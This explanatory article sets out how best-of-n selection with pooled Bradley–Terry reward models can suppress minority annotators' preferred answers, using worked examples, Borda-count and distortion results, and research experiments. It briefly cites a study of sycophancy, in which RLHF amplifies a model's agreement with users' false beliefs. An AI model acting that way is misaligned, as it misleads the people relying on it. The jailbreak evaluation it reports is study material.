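# Whose preferences win when best-of-n selection uses an aggregated reward model

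## How best-of-n selection and pooled reward models work

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model. The model answers the same prompt n times, a second program gives each answer a numerical score, and the highest-scoring answer goes to the user or into a set of training examples. The scoring program is usually a reward model, which is a language model trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers.

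The people who make those comparisons have different preferences. Some like blunt advice, for example, and others like tact. Developers normally pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single score to them, called a pooled reward. When a blunt answer and a tactful one compete, best-of-n returns only the one with the higher score. People who prefer the other answer can make up nearly half of those asked and still never see it.

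### One prompt and four answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a colleague who keeps taking credit for their work, and n is four. The base model, which writes the candidate answers, answers the question four times. The answers differ because language models choose each word partly by chance. One tells the user to confront the colleague today, another suggests a quiet word with the manager, a third suggests keeping a dated record and waiting, and the last is a vague paragraph about communication. These four answers are the candidate set. The reward model scores each answer together with the question, giving 2.1, 1.9, 1.2 and −0.3 in that order (the numbers are invented). The chatbot shows the user the highest-scoring answer, which is to confront the colleague, and discards the other three.

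Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the rule as

$$y = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_k)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the candidates and $r(x, y_k)$ is the score of candidate $k$. Only the order of the scores matters here. Multiplying all of them by a positive constant leaves the choice unchanged, as Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out. A lead of 0.2 wins as completely as a lead of 20.

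At n = 1, the user gets the base model's only answer. As n grows, the selected answers score higher and become less typical of the base model, which improves them only if the score measures the right thing. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average score of the selected answer kept rising with n, while the share of correct answers rose for a while and then fell. Advice about a colleague has no answer key to reveal such a gap, and a larger n still moves the output further towards whatever preferences the score reflects.

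The procedure's name depends on where the candidates come from and what happens to the winner. It is called reranking when the candidates already exist and the system orders them and shows the first. Reranking leaves the base model unchanged, so a company can use it with a model it does not own. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that uses feedback from users to improve another firm's in-car assistant. Techniques in this family often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each answer, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook still being updated.

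If developers instead train the model on the winning answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling. They choose a set of prompts, have the model write perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each, score them all, and fine-tune the model on the top ones. The model then tends to write answers like the winners on its first attempt. For anyone whose preferred answers lost, this is harder to notice and undo than reranking, because the losing answers are left out of the fine-tuning data, while a chat product that reranks still has them in memory and could show them.

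### Where the scores come from

To build a reward model, developers first show an annotator a prompt and two answers and ask which answer is better. The annotator may also be able to mark how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and an eight-point version that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain choice before training, leaving only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer from each judgement.

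To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a score and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred. The top two answers in the example score 2.1 and 1.9, which gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 55 per cent. The reward model therefore predicts that about 45 of every 100 comparisons would favour the quiet word with the manager, but best-of-n still discards that answer.

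Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each comparison the developers compute a loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13; if it scores that answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13. An optimiser then adjusts the reward model's parameters to bring down the average loss over the whole dataset, usually in a single pass, because further passes lead to overfitting.

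The loss includes the prompt and the two answers, but not the identity of the person who chose between them. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two leading answers and 55 prefer confrontation. The dataset then has 55 records favoring confrontation and 45 favoring the other answer, and the average loss for that pair is lowest when the score gap is 0.2. The gap would be the same whether all 100 annotators were close to indifferent and chose nearly at random, or 55 firmly held one view and 45 firmly held the opposite one, even though these situations are very different for the people involved.

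Lambert lists as an open question whether disagreement between annotators is "a source of noise, or a signal". A pooled Bradley–Terry fit treats it as noise around one scale, and much of the theory makes the same assumption. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n, with a well-chosen n, is an optimal way to win pairwise comparisons, provided the learned score agrees closely enough with a true reward about which of two answers is better. This result helps explain why best-of-n does so well in practice, but it assumes a single true reward. On a contested prompt, where groups prefer different candidates, a score that matches one group's ranking must differ from another's. Sriraman and Block also raise a philosophical doubt about whether a true numerical reward exists when nobody observes it directly.

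Some disagreement between annotators is lost before the reward model is trained. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere on one of its models, describes a majority vote of at least three annotators for preference data on tool use, so a two-to-one split would presumably be recorded as a plain win. Cohere trained its reward model in two stages. The first used about 4 million comparisons that the developers considered lower in quality and relabelled with an ensemble of existing reward models. The second used about 350,000 better ones, with some labels that reflected how strongly people preferred an answer. If the ensemble's label differed from the human annotation, the comparison was moved to the first stage. This is a reasonable way to catch careless work, but it probably also catches annotators with uncommon tastes, since their labels are more likely to differ from those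 of earlier reward models. In the first stage, the ensemble's labels replace theirs.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that, in random samples, human graders' preferences diverged on about 20 to 30 per cent of the preference data, mostly on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. Graders also tended to disagree when they had trouble judging whether an answer was helpful, so not all of the divergence reflects a clash of values. Apple trained a separate reward model to predict how coherent the judgements on a prompt would be, and favoured prompts with high coherence in further training. The change raised overall satisfaction in human evaluations by 1.3 to 2.0 per cent across locales. It plausibly also reduced training on prompts where people's preferences differ, which users still ask.

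The Bradley–Terry model is no longer the only design. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score, and cites evidence that such models generalise better. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists the inputs to such a model as the conversation so far, the user's request and two candidate answers. These inputs do not include the judge's identity either. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 most developers still used single-number Bradley–Terry models for tasks without a checkable answer. One example is the reward model for creative writing in *RLMR* (2025), for which people picked the better text in each of 200,000 pairs, with style among the criteria.

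### What developers report

Best-of-n selection was in use before chatbots made it important. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers drew several summaries from a model, scored them with a reward model and took the highest-scoring one, as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. Lambert names WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, and Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, as well-known later examples. Beirami and colleagues report that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on the responses that best-of-n selected.

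Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and large companies keep much of their work on it private. *Command A* gives one of the clearest accounts of current practice. To improve answers across 23 languages, Cohere collected responses to each prompt from all of its specialised models, scored them with its internal reward models, trained on the best one, and repeated the process. Human evaluators found that answers from language models could match or beat the human-written reference answers in many multilingual datasets, which is a reason to expect the method to stay in use. The method also meant that a handful of reward models determined what counted as a good answer in languages as different as Persian and Korean.

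Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, showed how to train a model to imitate the distribution of best-of-n winners, so that it needs to generate only one answer instead of n. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of BOND among the methods Google used to train the released model. Users of such a model get the effect of selection even though no selection takes place when they submit a prompt.

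Smaller projects use simpler versions of the step. *Helios* (2025), which presents a model for the energy sector, ranked candidates with a reward model and fine-tuned on the top few. *C2* (2026), a study of reward modelling, used a reward model to pick one of eight answers per prompt and trained an open model on the picks. Swapping in a different reward model, with the rest of the protocol unchanged, moved the trained model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 70.4 to 72.6 per cent.

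Reward models can also filter a whole pool of examples, rather than the answers to one prompt. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting more than ten million Chinese and English examples to fewer than 100,000, with reward-model scores as one of the filters, "following common practice". In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the best answer to every prompt keeps all five prompts, but taking the five highest scores overall keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Filtering by overall score can therefore drop entire prompts from the training data, even though there is little reason to trust comparisons of scores between prompts, because the Bradley–Terry loss compares answers to the same prompt. The Index developers also selected for diversity, which should reduce this problem.

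### When there is an answer key

All of this applies less strongly when a computer can check the answer. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for the mathematics section of an Indian entrance exam, the developers drew four solutions to each question and kept those whose final answer matched the known one. This form of rejection sampling uses no reward model or annotator preferences, so a wrong answer is rejected even if a majority would prefer it.

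Checkable tasks now make up a large part of training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the developers put nearly all of their effort after pre-training into data and practice environments, including tasks with reference solutions, and attributes essentially all of the gains to that work. But Sriraman and Block note that checking is impossible in the vast majority of real settings, and even code is only partly checkable. Cohere rewarded its model for the share of unit tests that a program passed, but also used annotators' preferences between programs, because people can dislike a correct program. The pooled human-preference score is still needed for style, tone and advice, where people are also most likely to disagree for good reasons.

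### Annotators, users and the public

Arguments about whose preferences a reward model reflects often conflate three groups of people. One group is the annotators, whose comparisons go into the training data. For the best-known models, most annotators are professionals who are hired through specialised vendors and work from detailed written instructions. Lambert asks whether they apply those instructions or their own values. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrowness of the labelling workforce as a main limitation of training on human feedback.

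Some users, the people who type the prompts, also supply preference data by clicking a thumb or voting on Arena, a public website that shows two models' answers side by side. NVIDIA trained the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* on a professional preference dataset, a set of Arena votes, and some synthetic safety data, so its score reflects both annotators' and users' preferences. The users who vote may not resemble those who don't.

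The public is an even wider group, and includes people who never use a chatbot but are affected by what it recommends. The colleague in the example took no part in the conversation, but has a stake in whether the advice is to confront them.

A group can be large in one of these populations and small in another, so the term "minority" is only meaningful relative to a specified population. For a pooled reward model, group size is measured in comparisons. A majority group is a set of people with shared preferences who supply more than half of the comparisons, and a minority group supplies less than half. Neither has to be a demographic group. One annotator who labels many comparisons can outweigh fifty who label only a few each. Developers also set some proportions themselves. Apple, for example, mixed English and multilingual data at 80 to 20 in its training, and such a ratio need not match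 the people who use the product.

When a group's preferred answer never appears, the cause may be a step well before the final selection. The vendor may have hired no annotators from the group, or a majority vote on each pair may have removed their judgements. Their comparisons may also have reached the dataset intact but been outnumbered there. If the base model never writes the answer, no reward model can select it. The answer may also have been a candidate and lost, for example by scoring 1.9 against another answer's 2.1. Any remedy depends on knowing which of these happened, because hiring more annotators would not make the base model write a missing answer, and a more varied base model would not correct lopsided scores.

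## A worked example with two groups and one score

Suppose annotators compare two types of answer to the same prompt, blunt ones (type A) and tactful ones (type B). Seventy per cent of the annotators prefer A and 30 per cent prefer B. The base model writes each type half the time. All answers of one type get the same score, and the pooled Bradley–Terry fit scores A higher than B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With these numbers, we can calculate exactly how often best-of-n selects the minority's preferred type.

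Best-of-n returns a B only if all n candidates are Bs, because a single A would outscore them. Each candidate has a one-half chance of being a B, so

$$P(\text{B wins}) = 0.5^n$$

The chance of getting a tactful answer is 50 per cent at n = 1, 6.25 per cent at n = 4, 0.39 per cent at n = 8 and about 0.0015 per cent at n = 16. At n = 16, someone who asked ten such questions a day would wait about 18 years, on average, for a tactful answer.

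The 70 per cent doesn't appear in the formula because the annotators' split only determines which type scores higher. How fast B disappears as n grows depends on how often the base model writes it. If the base model wrote B 90 per cent of the time, B would still win 66 per cent of selections at n = 4 and 19 per cent at n = 16. If it wrote B only 10 per cent of the time, B would win one selection in 10,000 at n = 4.

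At n = 16, nearly every selected answer is an A. Half the time, a single answer from the base model is also an A, and the two tie. Otherwise, 70 per cent of annotators prefer the selected answer. Counting a tie as half a win, the selected answers win 60 per cent of the time, so a developer who tested this system would see an improvement. But the win rate is 75 per cent among the majority and 25 per cent among the minority, who would have been better off without selection.

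### When answers of the same type vary in quality

Real answers of one type are not equally good, and a very good B can outscore a poor A. This slows B's decline. For example, let the scores of B answers spread evenly over a range one point wide, and let the A answers spread evenly over a range of the same width that sits d points higher, with d between 0 and 1. B's share of the selections is then

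$$P(\text{B wins}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\tfrac{d}{2}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right)^n\right]$$

At d = 1 the ranges only touch, and the formula gives 0.5^n again. The more they overlap, the longer B survives.

| n | Ranges do not overlap | Ranges overlap by half | Ranges overlap by four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 41% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 16% | 33% |
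| 8 | 0.39% | 5.0% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 0.50% | 9.3% |

To see what happens with other patterns of scores, let F(r) be the share of the base model's answers that score r or less. The chance that all n candidates score r or less is F(r)^n. Differentiating this gives the density of the winning score, and dividing by the base model's own density leaves

$$\frac{\text{density after selection}}{\text{density before selection}} = n\,F(r)^{n-1}$$

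when scores are continuous. At n = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely as before, while an answer of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Sriraman and Block use the fact that no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of n. An answer that the base model writes once in a thousand attempts therefore reaches the user at most 1.6 per cent of the time at n = 16, however much people like it.

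In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a rule about types of answer from this density. The rule covers any property of an answer, though they study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Selection changes the share of answers with the property by n times the covariance, under the base model, between having the property and F(r)^(n−1). When n is large, F(r)^(n−1) is close to zero except at the highest scores, so a type of answer gains share if it is common among the top-scoring answers, even if its average score is low.

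A minority type can therefore recover as n grows. Suppose every A scores 0.85, nine in ten Bs score 0, and the remaining Bs are exceptional and score 1. B's share falls from 50 per cent at n = 1 to 23 per cent at n = 4, then rises to 56 per cent at n = 16 and 96 per cent at n = 64, because a large candidate set nearly always includes an exceptional B. This requires a reward model that gives high scores to excellent responses in a style that most annotators like less. If pooled training lowers scores for the style itself, the exceptional Bs may not score 1.

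### A small divergence can hide a large loss

Researchers often summarise how far selection has moved a model with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To calculate it for best-of-n, replace r with u = F(r), which is uniform between 0 and 1 for the base model's answers:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

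The last step uses the remaining integral's value, −1/n. The formula gives 0.64 at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. Many papers treated it as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound when the model has a finite set of possible outputs. Their counterexample is the half-and-half case above, with one output scoring higher than the other. The true divergence there can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, because selection can at most reduce B's probability to zero.

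Beirami and colleagues explain that developers want a small divergence because it implies that the model has largely kept its capabilities. But a small divergence is weak evidence that a minority's answers have survived. Removing a type of answer that made up half of the base model's output produces a divergence of only 0.69, and removing one that made up a tenth produces a divergence of 0.11. A developer could stay well within a typical limit on divergence and still prevent the model from ever giving some users the answer they prefer.

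### A narrow lead counts as much as a wide one

If the annotators had split 99 to 1, the fit would have put A ahead by about 4.6 points. With a 51–49 split, the lead would have been only 0.04. In both cases B wins 6.25 per cent of selections at n = 4. A softened rule that sometimes returned the runner-up could take the size of the lead into account.

Ignoring the size of the gap can be useful. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, suggests that an objective based on ranks may be less sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the rewards. If a reward model wrongly scores one answer at 50 when 3 would have been enough to win, the mistake does no more harm than a wrong score of 3.

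With a near-even split, however, chance can decide which group loses most selections. If 51 per cent of the population prefers A and developers collect 100 comparisons, more than half of the comparisons will favour B about 38 per cent of the time. The fitted reward model then scores B higher, and at n = 4 the majority gets its preferred answer in one selection out of 16.

### Pooled training ranks answers by Borda count

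With two types of answer, the pooled fit gives the higher score to whichever type wins more comparisons. Real prompts have many possible answers, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how a pooled fit ranks them. They proved that it follows the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer:

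$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, and $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of annotators' choices between $a$ and $b$ that favour $a$.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, give a short proof. When training has found the best scores, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss. Working out the derivative shows that, for every answer a,

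$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big] = \mathbb{E}_b\big[p(a \succ b)\big]$$

The left side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for a, averaged over its opponents, and the right side is the Borda count. Raising r(a) always raises the left side, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

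The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. It also assumes that developers draw the two answers in each pair independently, and it weights each opponent by how often it appears in the comparisons. A real reward model has limited data and calculates all its scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a fitted reward model of a simple linear form can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The Borda count is therefore best understood as the target of pooled training, which a particular reward model may miss.

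Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone, while those above were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the rest. Average utility therefore rose steadily across the range. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility. By the definition of the Borda count, a divisive option with an average value of 0.9 ranks the same as an uncontroversial one worth 0.4.

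They also trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which half the comparisons reward helpful answers and the other half reward harmless ones, and tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the harmless one for 3.7 per cent of the prompts, and the one trained only on helpfulness did so for 52.4 per cent. The pooled model, trained on both, did so for 25.1 per cent. For those prompts, best-of-n selection with the pooled model would return the harmful answer if these two answers were the only candidates.

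### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm of pooling preferences with a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so answers that mention the grant get a lower pooled score. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

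If 80 per cent of customers have high incomes, and each group always chooses the content that suits it, answers about the grant score 1.39 points lower than the alternative. If the base model mentions the grant in half its answers, then under best-of-n selection with n = 4, only one student in 16 hears about it, regardless of income.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the student's income a *hidden context*, meaning something that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. If a student writes in the prompt that their family earns very little, their income is no longer hidden, and a reward model could learn to favour the grant for prompts like that one. But the students who most need to be told about the grant are those who have never heard of it, and they have no reason to mention their income.

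### Borda count is not majority rule

With three or more answers, the one with the highest Borda count may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose we add two answers to the original example, C and D, both weaker versions of the tactful B. The 70 per cent rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the 30 per cent rank them B, C, D, A. Suppose also that everyone always chooses according to their ranking and that developers compare all pairs equally often.

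| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Wins against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| C | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
| D | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

B gets the highest score, although 70 per cent of people prefer A to every other answer. A is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such options among the flaws that Bradley–Terry training inherits from Borda. Here the flaw helps the minority, because everyone prefers B to C and D, which raises B's average enough for it to win.

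The result depends on which answers the developers chose to compare. Without C and D in the training comparisons, A would win. The scores don't depend on which candidates are present at selection, so B beats A even when they are the only two. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the training comparisons especially natural for language models, which tend to write many near-copies of the same answer. The number of copies in the comparisons can then affect the scores, even though it is weak evidence of what people want.

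A step meant to clean up noisy labels can also reverse which group gets its way. Suppose the developers ask three annotators about each pair and keep only the majority verdict, as Cohere did for some of its data. A group with 70 per cent of the annotators wins 78 per cent of such votes. A's average rises to 78 per cent and B's falls to 74, so A now has the higher score. With large panels, A would win all its comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that taking majority votes before fitting produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win and always favours a Condorcet winner.

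Annotators could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the majority pretended that B was their least favourite of the four, B's average would fall to 30 per cent and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who understand how their comparisons will be used have a reason to do this.

### Compromises that few people love

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* in which no group gets what it strongly wants. A third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The last third slightly prefer medium summaries, valuing them at 1 and the others at 0. The average value is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. But with noisy choices, medium summaries win 50.3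 per cent of their comparisons with the other lengths, while long and short ones each win 49.8 per cent.

A difference of half a percentage point hardly matters when estimating what people like, but it is enough to decide best-of-n selection. If the base model writes each length a third of the time, medium summaries win 80 per cent of selections at n = 4 and 99.8 per cent at n = 16. That isn't necessarily a bad outcome, because every user gets something worth 1 to them, whereas always choosing long summaries would leave two-thirds of users with nothing. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, and mention the usual complaint that it rewards blandness.

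Shirali and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four possible replies. Borda ranked the third reply first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The fourth reply, "not at all likely", had the highest estimated average reward. A modest change in how often each reply appeared in the comparisons changed Borda's winner. The reward estimates depend on a model of choice, and survey replies are not chatbot answers, but the example shows that the problem can arise with ordinary differences of opinion.

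### When a minority cares more

In the original example, all that matters is which answer each person prefers. Now suppose the 70 per cent prefer A by only 0.1, while the 30 per cent prefer B by 1.0. On average B is better, because 0.3 × 1.0 is more than 0.7 × 0.1. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A still wins 70 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher pooled score.

People are not that consistent, particularly when they are close to indifferent. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter β for how reliably they choose the answer they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become perfectly consistent. A's share of the pooled comparisons is

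$$p(A \succ B) = 0.7\,\sigma(0.1\beta) + 0.3\,\sigma(-\beta)$$

| β | Majority members choosing A | Minority members choosing B | All choices for A | Higher pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 45% | B |
| 3 | 57% | 95% | 42% | B |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 44% | B |
| 10 | 73% | over 99% | 51% | A |
| 20 | 88% | over 99% | 62% | A |

The pooled score is higher for B until β reaches about 9.2, and higher for A above that, so the majority doesn't always win, even with only two answers. Noisy choices carry some information about how much people care, because members of the majority who barely mind often choose B, and their choices partly cancel out, while almost all of the minority choose B. Once β is high enough for minority members to choose B nearly every time, A scores higher only if the majority chooses it more than about 71 per cent of the time, since 0.7 × 0.71 is roughly a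 half.

Best-of-n turns this gradual change into a sudden one. At n = 4, B wins 94 per cent of selections when β is 9 and 6 per cent when β is 9.5. Clearer instructions and more careful annotators would raise β, so improving the labels could shift selection away from the answer preferred by the people who care most.

Relying on noise to protect minorities would be unwise. The calculation assumes that weak preferences produce inconsistent choices, but someone can slightly prefer bullet points to paragraphs and still choose them every time. People with strong preferences may also choose inconsistently because they are tired or reading in a second language, which would make their preferences look weak. It also isn't obvious how to compare one person's 0.1 with another person's 1.0.

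Even under these assumptions, comparisons capture strength of preference only up to a limit. At β = 5, a minority member already picks B 99 per cent of the time, so caring twice as much would add less than one percentage point. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the Borda count tends to give extreme preferences too little weight relative to average utility, though they add that this can be good, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also find that the pooled ranking matches average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, so that no answer is more divisive than another. Contested prompts are the most likely to break that condition.

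### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average utility a method can lose. It gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assumes noisy choices with parameter β, as above. A method's *distortion* is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. In the intensity example, if people get zero utility from the answer they don't prefer, A is worth 0.07 on average and B 0.30, so choosing A gives a ratio of about 4.3.

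Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 5 when β is 10. Their proof uses a small minority that values one answer at 1 and a large majority that slightly prefers everything else. They balance the groups so that every comparison comes out even, which leaves no way to tell which answer the minority cares about. A randomised voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves this limit.

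The Borda count does somewhat worse. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above, or 25 at β = 10. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, later reduced the upper bound to twice the expression, or about 10. For large β, Borda's worst case is therefore roughly twice that of the best possible method. These results assume a system that always returns the highest-scoring of all possible answers. Best-of-n approaches this as n grows, provided the base model has some chance of writing each answer.

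The most alarming result in *Distortion of AI Alignment* concerns a different procedure, reinforcement learning with a KL constraint, in which developers train the model to earn higher scores but limit how far it can move from the base model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In their example, nearly everyone likes answer c best, and most of the comparisons involve it, but the base model almost never writes it, so the trained model must in practice choose between a and b. Answer b gets the higher score because a tiny minority loves it, although a has a far higher average utility.

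That theorem doesn't cover best-of-n, which solves a different problem. But best-of-n would make the same mistake in this example, because c would hardly ever be among the candidates and b would outscore a. The risk comes from training the reward model on comparisons between answers unlike those the base model writes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues confirm this for reinforcement learning with clipped rewards. The distortion grows only in proportion to β when the comparisons and the base model's answers come from the same distribution, but the bound also grows with the size of the mismatch when they differ. The paper therefore presents the method as a decent way to maximise average utility, and one that usually doesn't fail just because users disagree.

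In practice some mismatch is likely. NVIDIA, for instance, trained a reward model partly on Arena votes, which compare answers from many different models. Gölz and colleagues also point out that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the two sides of a comparison are not independent draws. Arena's ranking of models also comes from a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, and Gölz and colleagues show that for some ways of choosing the pairs, the distortion has no upper limit.

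### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

More data would not solve the problem of intensity, because different populations can produce the same 55–45 split. It can come from the 70 and 30 per cent groups at β = 13, for whom B is better on average, or from people who all have the same slight preference for A. Any method that uses only anonymous comparisons must choose the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

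Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two answers and two types of user, no method can reliably learn which answers have the highest average reward without information about the annotators. One of their proofs starts with any population, adds people who are completely indifferent, and strengthens everyone else's preferences to keep the average rewards unchanged. With 99 indifferent people for every person who cares, those preferences must be a hundred times as strong, and the comparisons look almost like coin tosses. Adding more indifferent people in this way makes the data from populations with opposite average rewards nearly impossible to tell apart.

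They also argue that average reward is the natural target. A Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between one person's scores, so developers could add 10 to all of one group's scores without changing any predicted choice. This wouldn't change how an average ranks the answers. It could change the result of max-min selection, which chooses the answer whose lowest score across groups is highest, because the added 10 could change which group has the lowest score. This is a serious objection to comparing raw scores between groups, though it would be much weaker if developers had an independent way to put the groups on a common scale.

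Even a little information about annotators helps. Shirali and colleagues show that if developers can match each comparison with another by the same person, they can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct for it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people are in the population and in what proportions. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

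For the case where every type of user judges every pair, Shirali and colleagues construct a training loss that leads to the model with the best average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no loss that trains the language model directly on comparisons can also use the pairs on which types disagree and keep that guarantee. They conclude that developers who want to use those pairs have to train individualised reward models, which takes more training and storage.

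## Experiments that vary the size of the minority

In the worked example, an answer type that 30 per cent of annotators prefer almost disappears from the selections at n = 16. That calculation assumed a reward model that fits the annotators' choices perfectly. Real reward models learn from limited data and have to score answers unlike those in their training set, so a minority could do better or worse than the calculation suggests. A few research teams have tested this by varying the share of comparisons each annotator group supplies and measuring how well the result serves each group.

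### Positive reviews and short ones

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews, and built comparisons for two artificial groups. The majority supplied 80 per cent of the comparisons and always chose the more positive of two reviews, while the minority supplied 20 per cent and always chose the shorter. They fitted a single reward model to the mixture and trained GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model in small steps towards higher-scoring answers. The trained model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

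This result is slightly odd because the two groups did not want opposite things. The majority was indifferent to length, and the minority to sentiment. Given two equally positive reviews, the majority would choose more or less at random and the minority would choose the shorter, so the shorter review would win about 60 per cent of the pooled comparisons. A perfectly fitted pooled reward model would therefore score the shorter review higher, and best-of-n would return it. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the failure to the minority's small share, but something else probably contributed. Longer reviews may have had room for more praise, or the reward model may have learned the rarer pattern badly. GPT-2 did write short, positive reviews when the researchers gave each group its own reward model and trained on whichever group's reward was lower.

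### From equal groups to ten against one

In the larger experiment, the groups did conflict. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a one-line instruction for each group. One group chose responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other chose responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the two groups and fitted one pooled reward model to each mixture. They then measured each model's accuracy for each group, meaning how often it scored the group's preferred response higher.

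| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average, groups counted equally | Average, groups weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
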